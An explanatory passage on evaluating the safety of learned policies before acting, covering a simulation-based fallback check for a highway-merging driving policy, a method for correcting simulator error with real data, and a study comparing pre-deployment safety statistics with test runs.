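Simulation lets researchers test directly what happens if a car keeps driving. In *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving*, Hart and Knoll (2020) used simulation to check a policy just before the car acted on it. They had trained the policy by reinforcement learning to merge onto a highway, but it collided in 48% of episodes and succeeded in only 32%.

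The method makes several copies of the current traffic situation. In each copy, one nearby vehicle brakes at 2 metres per second squared, keeps its speed or accelerates at the same rate, regardless of what the other vehicles do. The software simulates each copy for one second with the learned policy in control. If the share of copies that end in a collision exceeds a threshold, a conventional lane-following controller drives instead.

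With the threshold at zero, the learned policy was in control 76% of the time. The car almost always reached its goal and had no collisions in 250 episodes. By the rule of three, the collision rate could still be as high as 1.2%, but that is far below 48%. The policy and the conventional controller achieved this result together, so it does not show that the policy itself had become safe.

The "actual world" in this experiment was also a simulation, run with the same software, so the check had an accurate model of how vehicles move, which it would not have on a real road. The check would also miss a collision more than a second away, or one caused by a driver who brakes much harder than 2 metres per second squared.

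More recent work tries to measure the simulator's errors and correct for them. Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, combine logged runs with runs generated by a learned model. In simplified form, their estimate is

Simulated average + average of (real outcome − simulated outcome)

Suppose a learned simulator predicts an average crash risk of 2% across all approaches if the driver continues. In a smaller set of real approaches where the driver did continue, 10% ended in a crash, but the simulator had predicted 3% for these. Adding the difference of 7 percentage points to the original 2% gives a corrected risk of 9%. The real data remove the simulator's average error, and the simulated data reduce the variance of the estimate if simulated and real outcomes are similar.

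Mandyam and colleagues tested two methods based on this idea on stock ordering, robot control and medical treatment, including real hospital records. Their confidence intervals reliably contained the true values and were at least as narrow as those from real data alone. The correction still depends on real runs, reweighted to match the target policy. If no driver in the log drove on, we can't measure the simulator's error for driving on, which is the action we want to evaluate.

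*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) compares what one can learn about a policy's safety before and after running it. It selects recordings, trains policies to imitate them, and calculates one guarantee from the dataset alone and others from running each policy for 2,000 episodes. Across 75 policies, each statistic available before running the policies explained only about a tenth of the variation in measured safety cost, too little to identify the unsafe policies.

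Test runs were much more informative. On all 15 tasks, the first 100 episodes gave the same result, safe or unsafe, as the full 2,000. But those results were based on average cost, and assessing the risk of rare crashes takes the longer test. 100 episodes without a crash show only that the risk is probably below 3%, while 2,000 lower that limit to 0.15%.
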